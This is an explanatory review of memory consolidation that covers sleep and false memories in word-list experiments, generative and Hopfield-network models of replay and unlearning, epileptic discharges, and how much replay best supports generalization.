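In *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?*, Newbury and Monaghan (2018) combined 13 such experiments with a total of 596 participants. Sleep had no reliable overall effect on false memories of the lures (g = 0.13). It increased them in the five recall experiments (0.61) but not in the eight recognition experiments (−0.15). List length made a larger difference, with false memories rising after sleep for ten-word lists (0.92) and falling for 15-word lists (−0.50). Newbury and Monaghan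 suggest that a long list activates the lure so strongly from the start that sleep can add little. That would explain a missing effect more easily than a reversed one. The comparison between list lengths is also uncertain, because only three experiments used ten-word lists and every experiment with 15-word lists used recognition.

Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in a much larger study, *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*. A journal reviews a registered report's plan before the researchers collect data, which makes it hard to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. The 488 participants took part online, and each studied 20 lists of only eight words. About half recalled the words immediately, and the rest did so 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake.

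| Average number recalled after 12 hours | Sleep | Awake |
|---|---|---|
| List words (of 160) | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| Lures (of 20) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Other wrong words | 6.8 | 10.1 |

The difference in lures is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with half of one in Payne's overnight experiment. It was statistically significant only after Mak and colleagues made a planned adjustment for the number of other wrong words (p = 0.045, compared with 0.29 unadjusted). A supplementary Bayesian analysis favoured no sleep effect on lures by about 13 to 1, though the method tends to favour the simpler hypothesis. The evidence is clearer that sleepers recalled more list words and made fewer unrelated errors. Time of day explains some of the difference in errors, since people tested immediately also made more of them in the evening.

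A full night's sleep is better described as preserving gist than as adding errors. Mak's participants recalled about 2.6 lures immediately after study and 2.7 after a night's sleep, while the number of list words they recalled fell from 22.8 to 17.3. Payne's overnight results show the same pattern. Such a memory becomes less accurate without gaining any false items, because true details fade while the lure remains. The nap experiment is the best evidence that sleep does more than preserve lures, but it had only 30 participants.

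### How one mechanism both generalizes and distorts

*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) presents a computer model that explains why gist and error might go together. An autoassociative network represents the hippocampus. It stores each episode quickly, linking the parts of a pattern so that a fragment can bring back the whole. Later, random activity makes the network settle into one stored pattern after another, and these patterns become the training data for a second network, which represents the neocortex.

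The second network is a variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses an experience x into a short code z, and the other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the code. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes the encoder assigns to x, p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a bell curve centered on zero, and D is the KL divergence. The second term penalizes unusual or very precise codes. Because of this penalty and the code's short length, the network can't copy every scene in full. It does best by learning what scenes have in common, such as that kitchens have sinks, and using the code for what varies.

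At recall, the encoder turns a partial cue into a code, and the decoder generates a complete scene from it. The decoder fills in any detail missing from the code with what was typical of its training data. It can also generate scenes that never happened, which is how the model accounts for imagination. The hippocampus can keep the unique elements that the generative network predicts badly. The distortions grow as consolidation proceeds and recall depends more on the generative network.

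One such distortion is boundary extension, in which people remember a close-up photograph as having shown more of the surroundings than it did. A toy version with one number (much simpler than the simulations) shows how the error arises. Suppose photographs are taken from 3 metres away on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that a memory trace y records the distance with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1 metre. If both follow bell curves, the estimate with the lowest average squared error lies halfway between the trace and the typical value:

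estimate = 3 + ½ (y − 3)

Knowing what photographs are usually like halves the average squared error, from 1 to 0.5. But a close-up taken from 1 metre is reconstructed, on average, as if taken from 2 metres, with more of the surroundings in view, and its expected squared error rises from 1 to 1.25. About one photograph in twelve is unusual enough to come out worse, and the errors are always biased towards the typical. Adjusting the ½ cannot remove this bias and keep the benefit. Doing both requires a separate record of the unusual cases, a role Spens and Burgess assign to the hippocampus.

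The lure in the word-list task fits this account well, since "doctor" is what a network that has learned about hospitals would supply. The sleep experiments give less support to the model's prediction that distortions increase with consolidation, because lure recall changed little overnight in Mak's study. But one night may be too short. Mak and colleagues expect memories to change gradually over weeks or months, and Payne and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tested two days after studying the lists recalled lures at a higher rate than the words they had heard.

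Outside information enters this model only when the hippocampus stores an episode. After that, training compares the cortex's reconstruction with the replayed pattern over many passes, never with the original event, and nothing selects the replayed patterns for accuracy. That matters little as long as the stored pattern is faithful. A later model, described in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, relaxes that assumption. Its hippocampus stores 500 short stories in compressed form, and a language model standing in for the neocortex fills them out again before training on the result. The cortex therefore trains partly on its own guesses. Its versions of the stories moved closer to the stored ones as training went on, but still contained distortions. (Repeated over generations of models, a similar drift towards the typical is one way that recursive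 training loses rare cases.)

### Epileptic discharges that imitate ripples

If the cortex learns whatever the hippocampus sends it, a faulty signal should do damage. Temporal lobe epilepsy provides a natural test because, between seizures, the hippocampus produces interictal discharges, which are brief bursts of abnormally synchronized firing. Researchers regard these discharges as an exaggerated form of the ripple, according to *Prolongation of cortical sleep spindles during hippocampal interictal epileptiform discharges* (2022).

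In 2016 Jennifer Gelinas and colleagues studied these discharges in rats whose hippocampus they had made epileptic by kindling, a series of electrically induced seizures. The rats learned where three rewards were hidden in a maze and returned to it the next day. NYU's *Seizures Disrupt Memory Network*, Gelinas's own summary, reports that rats with more discharges during NREM sleep remembered the reward locations less well. Each discharge tended to set off a spindle in the prefrontal cortex, just as a ripple normally does. NIH's *Seizures disrupt memory network* (2016) reports that this happened even in REM sleep and waking, when spindles do not normally follow ripples. Recordings from four patients showed the same coupling. Gelinas suggests that the discharges may broadcast "nonsense" to the cortex, which responds as if it had information to store.

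The discharges might have impaired memory only by displacing replay, without the cortex learning anything from them. The rats with more discharges also had fewer ripples, and the experiments that blocked ripples in healthy rats suggest that this alone could impair memory.

Ferrero, Hassan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Closed-loop electrical stimulation prevents focal epilepsy progression and long-term memory impairment*. They triggered artificial discharges in the hippocampus of healthy rats with a pulse every five seconds, day after day. Eventually the prefrontal cortex began to produce its own discharges, even when the hippocampus was producing none. The pulses carried no information about anything the rats had done, but they caused a lasting change in the cortex.

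Ferrero and colleagues then stimulated the cortex of kindled rats each time they detected a hippocampal discharge, for about seven hours after each maze lesson. The stimulation prevented the spindle. The six treated rats remembered the hidden rewards as well as they had before kindling, while four untreated rats and four that received the same number of pulses at unrelated times got steadily worse. The treatment did not reduce the discharges in the hippocampus, so the harm seems to depend on how the cortex responds to them. However, the treated rats were also less likely to develop convulsive seizures, and a milder disease may have helped their memory as well.

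Human results agree with this but are correlational. *The effect of interictal epileptic discharges and following spindles* reports that changes across sleep in patients' performance on a practised sequence of movements were related to the number of discharges followed by spindles, but not to the total number of discharges. *Hippocampal interictal discharges induce frontal spindles and enhance spindle–slow oscillation coupling* confirms that discharges increase frontal spindles in patients. It also links hippocampal discharges closely to accelerated long-term forgetting, in which memories of events fade over days to weeks, though nobody yet knows how the two are connected. The brain may also replay the discharges. *Altered Sleep-Related Consolidation and Neurocognitive Comorbidity in CECTS*, a review of a childhood epilepsy, says that recordings from patients with treatment-resistant epilepsy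 showed that slow-wave sleep preferentially reactivates the patterns of discharges, much as it does those of real experiences.

These findings make it unlikely that the cortex responds only to hippocampal signals that represent something, but they don't rule out safeguards in a healthy brain. An epileptic discharge is far stronger and more synchronized than a ripple, so it might overwhelm a filter that handles ordinary errors well. Selection could also happen earlier, when the hippocampus selects what to replay, as the work on waking ripples in rodents suggests. The rats and patients forgot things, but none of these studies found that they remembered something false. Epilepsy therefore provides evidence about the transfer of noise, but only indirect evidence about false memories.

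### Is the loss of detail a failure?

Payne and colleagues argue that such false memories may not be a failure. A good memory system might keep the theme of related material and drop the details, and someone who remembers that a list was about medicine has kept the most useful thing about it. Network simulations lend this some support. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* reports that replaying prototypes, which are idealized examples of each category, improved a large vision network's knowledge of categories. It concludes that people who are consolidating categories probably replay imagined examples rather than exact copies of what they saw.

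The opposing position is that consolidation should preserve the episode, and that gist remains when consolidation fails. Sleep can clearly preserve details. Payne and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people learned the positions of objects while smelling roses. When the researchers released the scent again during slow-wave sleep, activity in the hippocampus rose, and people remembered the positions better in the morning. Witkowski and colleagues consider it well established, in a review, that such cues during sleep strengthen the individual memories associated with them. How the cues affect generalization is much less clear.

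The word-list results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of either view. In both large recall experiments, people recalled more list words after a night's sleep than after a day awake, which they should not have done if sleep existed to discard detail. But the lures did not fade as fast as the words, as they should have if sleep existed to protect the exact record. More likely, detail is lost mainly through ordinary forgetting, which sleep slows, and gist survives because many memories support it at once. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the person needs to remember. For example, knowing what photographs are usually like improves memory of most photographs but worsens memory of an unusual close-up.

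## Unlearning in a Hopfield network, where the network's own states first help and then erase memory

Once a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, stores several patterns, it also settles into blends that nobody stored, much like the false recall of "doctor" in the word-list experiments. In 1983 two groups independently proposed a fix, which was to let the network run freely and then weaken whatever state it reached. This is self-generated training with the sign reversed, since replay is supposed to strengthen what it reactivates. Unlearning improves memory at first but destroys it if continued too long.

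### How the network stores and recalls patterns

The network that Hopfield (1982) described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* has N units, each in state +1 or −1. A memory is a pattern ξ of N such values. Every pair of units shares a connection, equally strong in both directions, with the weight

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where the sum runs over the stored patterns. Units that mostly agree across the patterns get a positive weight, and units that mostly disagree get a negative one. No unit connects to itself.

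To recall a memory, we set the units to a damaged version of it and update them one at a time. Each unit adds up its input, hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ, and takes the sign of the total. The energy of a state s is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

If a unit's state differs from the sign of its input hᵢ, flipping it lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. Every change therefore lowers the energy, so the network must eventually stop in a valley, a state whose energy no single flip can lower.

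The overlap m between two states s and ξ is the average of sᵢξᵢ over all units. It is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Apart from a constant, the energy of a state is −N/2 times the sum of its squared overlaps with the stored patterns, so a stored pattern that has no overlap with the others has an energy of −N/2.

Some valleys hold states that nobody stored. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, give an example with 16 units:

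| | First eight units | Last eight units |
|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | ++++−−−− | ++−+−+−− |
| Memory 2 | ++++−−−− | −−+−+−++ |
| Memory 3 | ++−−++−− | +−−++−−+ |
| Spurious state | ++++−−−− | +−−++−−+ |

Each unit of the spurious state takes the majority value of the three memories. The first two memories agree on the first half of the units and have opposite values on the second half, so the third memory determines the second half. The paper's analogy is a person who knows a white Walter, a black Walter and a grey Harold, and falsely remembers a grey Walter. The spurious state matches each memory on 12 units and differs on 4, so each overlap is ½. Its energy is −(N/2) × ¾, or −3N/8. This valley is shallower than a memory's, but the network can still get stuck in it.

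Such mixtures soon outnumber the memories. Ten patterns already contain 120 sets of three, and larger odd-numbered sets can blend as well.

The stored patterns also interfere with each other directly. When the network is in one stored pattern, that pattern pushes every unit the right way with strength 1, while the other patterns add a random push with a standard deviation of about √(P/N), where P is the number of patterns and N is the number of units. At 0.14 patterns per unit, the standard deviation is 0.37, which is enough to push about four units in a thousand the wrong way. Each wrong unit then disturbs the rest, and above roughly 0.138 patterns per unit the errors multiply and the network loses all its memories at once. Physicists also call this catastrophic forgetting, though the cause is overload rather than training only on new material. Changing the weights can raise the capacity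 a great deal, because the theoretical limit for random patterns in a symmetric network is one pattern per unit.

### Reverse learning in dreams and in the model

In *The function of dream sleep* (1983), Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison also started from overload. They argued that an overloaded network may make bizarre associations, fall into the same few states whatever the input, or respond to inputs that should evoke nothing, and they compared these symptoms to fantasy, obsession and hallucination. They thought the cortex could hardly avoid such "parasitic" modes, because growth and experience keep altering its connections. The remedy would be to cut the network off from its inputs and outputs, excite it at random, and weaken whatever activity came up. They summarized their proposal as "We dream in order to forget." REM sleep looked like a good match, since the cortex is active, the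 muscles are slack, and the brain stem keeps stimulating the forebrain.

Hopfield and colleagues had arrived at the same procedure without thinking about sleep. Their program sets the units at random, lets the network settle into a state σ, subtracts (ε/N)σᵢσⱼ from every weight, and repeats. Later researchers call each of these steps a dream. With ε = 0.01, a dream is a hundredth as strong as learning a pattern once.

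They tested this on a network of 32 units storing five memories, and counted how many random starts led to each memory. Before unlearning, the easiest memory to reach attracted three times as many starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced that ratio to 1.4, and fewer starts ended in spurious states. Crick and Mitchison repeated the simulations and confirmed the general result.

### Why unlearning hurts mixtures more than memories

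Subtracting (ε/N)σᵢσⱼ from the weights changes the energy of any state s by

ΔE = (ε/2N) Σ σᵢσⱼsᵢsⱼ = (εN/2) m²

where m is the overlap between s and σ. (The missing self-connections shift every state's energy by the same small amount, which makes no difference.) Suppose the network settles into a mixture of three memories. The mixture overlaps itself by 1, so its energy rises by εN/2. Each of the three memories overlaps it by ½ and rises by only a quarter as much. Memories outside the mixture hardly move.

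In a large network with three unrelated patterns, the most weakly supported units of the mixture receive an input of ½ toward their current state. Each dream that ends in the mixture reduces this input by ε, so with ε = 0.01 the mixture stops being stable after 50 such dreams. By then the input that supports each memory is still at least 0.75, down from 1.

The procedure raises the energy of any state a dream settles into, true memories as much as spurious ones. Early on, weakening true memories is useful, because random starts lead most often to the memories with the widest valleys, and weakening those makes the memories more equally easy to retrieve. But the procedure never restores what it weakens, so continued dreaming eventually erases the memories.

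### What happens after too many dreams

Hopfield and colleagues warned that too much unlearning would destroy the stored memories. Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenvector dreaming*, measured the safety margin of the unit closest to flipping in any memory, using networks of 400 units. Below about 0.59 patterns per unit, this margin starts negative, becomes positive, peaks and then turns negative again as unlearning continues. Recall from damaged patterns was best when the margin first became positive, well before the peak, where the memories were most stable.

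Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, instead counted recalled memories, allowing errors in up to 2 per cent of units. In a lightly loaded network, which could already recall every memory, dreaming made no difference at first and then erased them all. In an overloaded network, the count rose from zero to a peak and then fell back to zero. They estimate that the network can handle about 0.86 patterns per unit if dreaming stops at the best moment, around six times the original limit. The lower figure of 0.59 applies when every unit must be correct.

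Benedetti and colleagues explain the rise and fall with the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. An eigenvalue measures how strongly the weights support one direction, meaning one particular combination of the stored patterns. Chance resemblances between patterns make some directions much stronger than others. Dreams mainly reduce the strongest, so at first they level the differences. Once the directions are level, further dreams wear them all down together. In a simplified version of the procedure, each dream takes ε from whichever direction is strongest at that moment. Each stored pattern contributed a total strength of 1, so P patterns are used up after P/ε dreams. For 80 patterns in 200 units with ε = 0.01, that is 8,000 dreams. (Repeated self-distillation can also help and then harm, as each round shrinks the fitted function a little further.)

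The starting states are random, so no outside information enters once the patterns are stored. Even so, Benedetti, Ventura and colleagues (2022) found in *Supervised perceptron learning vs unsupervised Hebbian unlearning* that unlearning produced valleys about as wide as those produced by a supervised method. The supervised method corrects the weights by checking them against the stored patterns. The weights must already have held the information needed for unlearning to work, in a form that simple downhill recall could not use. The language models that improved by training on their own most probable answers gained in much the same way.

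It is hard to tell when to stop unlearning. Counting the memories that the network recalls correctly would show when to stop, but this requires a copy of the original memories for comparison.

### Unlearning that slows down by itself

One solution is to make each subtraction shrink as the weights do. Semenov and Shuvalova, in *Some results on convergent unlearning algorithm*, study a rule that does this by subtracting products of the units' inputs, which weaken with the weights, instead of products of their states. If ε is small enough, the procedure ends with the weights equally strong in every direction the memories span, but if ε is too large, the network loses its memory completely. The safe limit depends on the patterns, so a user may not know it in advance.

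Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, analyse a rule that makes a single correction without first letting the network settle. The correction is based on how pairs of units vary together while random noise keeps the network's state changing. Their theory and simulations suggest that this also suppresses spurious states, so the benefit does not depend on unlearning them one at a time.

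Rules that only remove have another weakness, which appears when the units themselves are noisy. The directions become equal, but they also become faint. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, compensate by multiplying the weights by 1 + t, where t is the amount of sleep. A direction of strength λ then becomes

λ(1 + t) / (1 + tλ)

At t = 5, removal alone would shrink a strong direction from λ = 3 to 0.19 and a weak one from λ = 0.2 to 0.10, where noise could easily swamp both. With the extra factor, they end up at 1.13 and 0.60. The capacity rises from 0.138 patterns per unit without sleep to about 0.4 at t = 1 and 0.8 at t = 5, and approaches 1 with unlimited sleep.

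Fachechi and colleagues call the factor 1 + t reinforcement of the memories, and they show that neither half of the rule does much alone. But the factor multiplies every weight equally, so it restores the weights' strength without distinguishing memories from spurious states. The formula also requires inverting a matrix that covers all the patterns, which a synapse with access only to its own two neurons could not do.

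### Daydreaming, which shows the network its memories again

Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, put the true patterns back into the loop. At each step their program picks a stored pattern ξ at random, lets the network settle from noise into a state σ, and changes every weight by

(1/τN)(ξᵢξⱼ − σᵢσⱼ)

where a larger τ means smaller steps. The first term deepens the valley of a real memory and the second raises the state the network reached. If the two are the same, they cancel exactly and nothing changes. A network that visits its memories about as often as the program presents them is therefore left alone on average, whereas plain unlearning would go on weakening them.

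With 1,000 units, 400 patterns and τ = 256, recall stopped changing after about 256 epochs of 1,000 steps each. The network could then restore a pattern from a copy with about 15 per cent of its units wrong. In other runs, Serricchio and colleagues continued for 32,768 epochs without the memories breaking down. Storage reached the theoretical limit of one random pattern per unit. At that limit, however, the valleys are so narrow that the network can recall a pattern only from an almost perfect copy.

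This stability depends on continuing outside information, because the program needs an intact record of every pattern. A system with such a record could look the patterns up instead. In the brain, the hippocampus could hold that record for recent episodes, but it isn't obvious that it could do so for older knowledge.

Marinari and colleagues also varied the number of learning and dreaming steps in each cycle and found that the network did well only when the two were about equal. With too much dreaming it forgot everything, even though the program kept presenting the true patterns. They think evolution would have trouble finding such a narrow optimum, and they also studied networks whose weights cannot exceed a fixed size, as is presumably true of synapses. Such a network keeps some recent memories however many it is given, but far fewer than a network with unlimited weights can hold. Dreaming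 raised the number about threefold, from 0.043 to 0.139 memories per unit in their estimate for very large networks. A wide range of ratios of learning to dreaming worked, although too much dreaming still erased everything.

Real patterns of nerve-cell activity are also lopsided, because most cells are silent at any moment. Doi, Ohzeki and Ricci-Tersenghi (2026), in *Daydreaming algorithm for Biased Patterns*, adapted the rule by subtracting each unit's average before comparing patterns. It then worked equally well whether 50 or 80 per cent of the units were in the +1 state. Making all the memory directions equally strong shrank the valleys, while halving the differences in strength did no harm, so part of what plain unlearning removes is worth keeping. Showing the true patterns again prevents the collapse, but longer training can still make recall slightly worse. This happened after 2,048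 epochs in one test with patterns that were both lopsided and related to one another, and Doi and colleagues cannot yet explain it.

Stable states that were never stored can even be useful. When Serricchio and colleagues trained a network of 196 units on more than 10,000 handwritten digits, it could no longer hold the individual images. Its stable states moved towards typical digits, and it responded to new images much as it did to the ones it was trained on. A stable blend of many threes is spurious by the original definition, but it also roughly shows what a three looks like. A rule that weakened all such blends would remove what the network had learned about typical digits along with the errors.

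### Does sleep weaken unwanted states?

Crick and Mitchison noted that newborns may spend eight hours a day in REM sleep, and that animals deprived of it usually make some of it up later. These facts show that REM sleep matters, but not what it does. Much of the evidence on replay suggests that sleep strengthens memories, since blocking ripples in sleeping rats impairs memory and boosting them in mice improves it. But those experiments mostly concern non-REM sleep, so REM sleep could still weaken them.

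Two studies in mice support some weakening during REM sleep. Wei Li, Wen-Biao Gan and colleagues reported in *REM sleep selectively prunes and maintains new synapses in development and learning* (2017) that REM sleep removed some newly formed connections in the motor cortex and strengthened others. In *REM sleep-active MCH neurons are involved in forgetting hippocampus-dependent memories* (2019), Izawa and colleagues silenced a group of cells in the hypothalamus during REM sleep, and the mice remembered better afterwards, which suggests that these cells promote forgetting. But the memories that improved were of real experiences. Neither study identified a false or parasitic state and showed that sleep weakened it.

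The word-list experiments come closer to testing that in people, if we take a lure such as "doctor" as a rough counterpart of a mixture. Unlearning predicts that lures fade faster overnight than real words. In the large study by Mak and colleagues, the number of lures hardly changed while recall of real words fell. But a full night contains every stage of sleep, so another process could have hidden an effect of REM.

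Dream content is an even weaker test. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* points out that if the brain unlearns memories that are too deeply imprinted, as well as accidental blends, dreams should consist mostly of meaningful, emotional material. Many dreams do, but other theories of dreaming also predict this.

Under Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, sleep also weakens synapses, but for a different reason. They propose that learning during the day strengthens synapses overall, which uses energy and space and leaves less capacity for new learning, and that sleep, especially slow-wave sleep, scales them back down. Fachechi and colleagues attribute the overall reduction to REM sleep instead, but did not test this.

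To remove spurious states from a Hopfield network, as unlearning does, sleep would have to weaken some connections more than others. Scaling all the weights equally would not be enough. If every weight falls by a fifth, every input also falls by a fifth and keeps its sign, so each unit behaves exactly as before, and all the memories and spurious states survive. If the units are noisy, scaling also makes recall less reliable, which is the problem that Fachechi's extra factor corrects.

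De Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues, in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (2017), measured thousands of synapses in the mouse cortex under an electron microscope. The area of contact was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after waking, but the largest synapses changed little. This is good evidence that sleep downscales synapses, though not uniformly. However, a spurious state in a Hopfield network depends on the same connections as the memories it blends, so we can't tell from the size of synapses whether sleep has weakened the blend more than the memories.

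## How much replay is best in a model of teacher, notebook and student

Too much unlearning erases a Hopfield network's memories. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) shows that too much replay can instead leave a learner that recalls its past accurately but predicts new cases badly. In the paper's model, a teacher network represents the environment, a notebook network the hippocampus and a student network the neocortex. The student learns offline from experiences that the notebook reactivates, and the best amount of replay depends on how predictable the teacher is.

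### The three networks

Each experience consists of an input x, which is a list of N numbers, and a single output y. In a mouse, x might include the sound of an owl and the smell of a snake, and y might be the activity of a neuron linked to freezing. The teacher produces the output by the rule

y = w̄·x + ε

where w̄ is a fixed list of N weights and ε is random noise, different for each experience. The signal-to-noise ratio is

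SNR = σ_w² / σ_ε²

the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. Sun and colleagues scale the two variances to add up to 1, so at an SNR of 4 the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the output and noise for the other 20. The noise need not be true randomness. If the rule is too complex for the student, or depends on inputs the student can't observe, the unexplained remainder has much the same effect.

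The student predicts ŷ = w·x, and its weights w start at zero. Its training error is the average squared difference between y and ŷ over the P stored experiences. Its generalization error is the same average over new experiences from the same teacher. The ratio α = P/N is the number of stored experiences per weight. In the main simulations, P and N were both 100.

The notebook is a Hopfield network of 2,000 units. It stores each experience in one step by linking a random pattern of 100 active units to the student's input and output. Offline, the notebook starts from a random state and settles into a stored pattern, which reactivates the matching input and output in the student. Each epoch consists of 100 such reactivations, after which the student takes a gradient step towards the replayed outputs. The stored experiences, including their noise, are the only outside information, and nothing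 selects among them.

### Predictable and unpredictable teachers

The notebook recalls stored experiences well from the start but predicts new ones poorly. A new input with 100 dimensions is almost always far from every stored input, so the notebook retrieves an unrelated output, with about twice the squared error of always answering zero.

Sun and colleagues trained students on three teachers. With a noiseless teacher, the student's generalization error fell for as long as replay continued. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, it fell and then rose. At a ratio of 0.05, almost any replay increased it. The student's training error, which reflects its memory of past examples, fell in all three cases, so it could not have shown when to stop replay. With a noisy enough teacher, unlimited replay left the student predicting worse than chance.

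Earlier models of complementary learning systems did not have this problem because they learned reliable facts, such as that a robin can fly. McClelland said in Nautilus' *The Usefulness of a Memory Guides Where the Brain Saves It* that the new model "addresses aspects of generalization" his group had not considered.

Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a memory when more replay would harm generalization. The student then stores noisy experiences only partly, and the notebook keeps the full record.

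### Why stopping early works

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out the mathematics behind these curves. They divide the inputs into independent directions, each a particular combination of input features. The eigenvalue λ of a direction measures how much the stored inputs vary along it. If the student's weights start at zero, the expected squared error of its weight in one direction after training time t is

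σ_w² e^(−2λt) + (σ_ε²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

The first term is the part of the rule the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks to zero. The second is the noise the student has fitted, and it grows towards σ_ε²/λ. A weak direction, with a small λ, is therefore slow to learn and ends up with more noise. The stored inputs hardly vary along it, so the student needs a large weight there to fit even a little noise.

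Suppose σ_w² is 1 and σ_ε² is 0.25, which gives an SNR of 4, and the data have one strong direction (λ = 2) and one weak direction (λ = 0.1).

| Training time | Error, strong direction | Error, weak direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.841 | 0.953 |
| 3.3 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.134 | 1.259 |
| Unlimited | 0.125 | 2.500 | 2.625 |

By time 1 the student has learned the strong direction about as well as it ever will. More replay improves the weak direction until about time 3.3, and after that it adds more noise than signal. With unlimited replay the student ends up worse than before it learned anything. New experiences vary equally in both directions, so the bad weight in the weak direction counts fully toward the error on them, even though it barely affected the error on the stored examples.

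For a single direction, the best stopping time is approximately

t = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ · SNR)

or 1.1 for the strong direction and 3.4 for the weak one. No single time suits both, but the compromise costs little. Advani and Saxe found that early stopping comes within 3 per cent of the best that any method can achieve in this setting, which is an optimally chosen penalty on large weights. The same mathematics shows how little there is to gain from the least predictable teacher. At an SNR of 0.05, even ideal training would reduce the error on new cases by only about 0.2 per cent.

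Stopping early works by keeping the weights small, especially in weak directions. (Adding noise to the inputs can restrain the same weights, an idea behind one theory of dreaming.)

Overfitting is worst when the number of experiences equals the number of weights. In large networks the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)². At α = 4 they run from 1 to 9, so the inputs vary substantially in every direction. At α = 1, where the two numbers are equal, they run from 0 to 4, and the inputs vary so little in some directions that noise causes very large errors in the weights there. With fewer experiences than weights, the inputs don't vary at all in some directions, so the student fits neither signal nor noise in them.

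The notebook is also most useful near α = 1, provided the teacher is fairly predictable. Sun and colleagues compared the full system with a student that saw each experience only once. Replay gave the largest advantage when experience was limited, since a student with unlimited new experiences would not need a notebook.

Developers of language models who run short of new text must also decide how many times to repeat the text they have. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for a simple linear model that the first few passes through a dataset are worth nearly as much as the same amount of new data. The benefit then levels off, but later for larger datasets. The usual rule of thumb for language models is about four passes, but *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the developers of the model Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. *Dynamics of neural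 scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) finds that training should stop earlier when the data are noisier, and that in its model the best stopping time does not depend on the number of examples.

### How a brain could tell when to stop

The student can't measure its generalization error directly, but Sun and colleagues show several ways to estimate it. One is to set aside about a tenth of the stored experiences, never train on them, and stop when the student's error on them starts to rise. Another is to estimate how predictable the teacher is. The student learns faster at first from a more predictable teacher, so its initial learning speed is a good clue.

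Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain sets aside memories for testing and think it may use cruder, possibly misleading signals. Their theory predicts that people should consolidate frequent misinformation less than rare but reliable information, but that prediction would fail if the brain treated frequency as a sign of predictability. They suggest that a chemical signal such as acetylcholine might mark unpredictable experiences for less replay. Kumaran and colleagues emphasize a different criterion, the animal's goals, so that replay can favour important experiences over common ones. The two criteria conflict when an experience is important but unpredictable.

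### Which memories should still need the hippocampus

To simulate hippocampal damage, Sun and colleagues removed the notebook at different times after learning and tested what the student could still recall. With unlimited replay, older memories always survived better than recent ones. With regulated replay, the result depended on how predictable the teacher was. Memories of predictable experiences showed the same gradient, but memories of unpredictable experiences had stayed in the notebook, so the student lost old and recent ones alike. If the student had already learned a great deal about a predictable teacher, removing the notebook did not impair memories of any age.

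A single experience can contain both kinds of information. A girl who spends a day at a lake with her father might learn that strawberries taste sweet, which will help her in future. His shirt happened to match the strawberries, and on this theory she would always need her hippocampus to remember that coincidence. Arbitrary facts can still be predictable. Nothing about the word "Paris" implies that it is the capital of France, but the fact is the same every time she comes across it.

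Some patients fit this prediction well. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could no longer relive events from any part of his life, but he kept much of his earlier knowledge about himself and the world. His brain damage was widespread, though, so the loss of his hippocampus may not explain the whole pattern. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies, finds a similar division more generally. People with damage to the hippocampus on both sides can usually give their home address but struggle to recall vivid episodes, whether recent or remote.

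Other patients do show a gradient. *Human brain activity and functional connectivity associated with verbal long-term memory consolidation* cites people with damage only to the hippocampus who could still retrieve memories several years old. But *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, which compares many studies of patients with varied brain damage, concludes that the standard graded pattern is less reproducible than many researchers think.

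Rat experiments also disagree. Kim and Fanselow found that hippocampal damage disrupted rats' recent memories of a place where they had received shocks, but not older ones. *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, a researcher's account of his laboratory's work, reports that his group tried many versions of the experiment and never found a reliable gradient. Kim and Fanselow had paired the place and a tone with shock 15 times, more than the researcher's animal care committee would allow in one session. *Suppression of Neurotoxic Lesion-Induced Seizure Activity* criticizes another report of a gradient for analyzing only the 64-second period, out of eight, in which each rat froze most.

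Differences in predictability could explain these conflicts. Fifteen shocks in the same cage, for example, might make the danger seem more predictable than a few would. But this explanation came after the results, and nobody has an independent way to measure the SNR of a rat's experience in the cage. If the results had been the opposite, someone could probably have found a reason to call the task unpredictable. Sun and colleagues call the match between past experiments and predictability "intriguing but inconclusive".

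### Rival explanations

Multiple trace theory explains the same amnesia by how detailed a memory is. According to *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, the theory holds that episodic memories always depend on the hippocampus and that each retrieval creates a new trace. If the hippocampus is damaged, only factual knowledge without its context may remain. Contextual binding theory similarly holds that the hippocampus permanently links items to the context in which a person encountered them.

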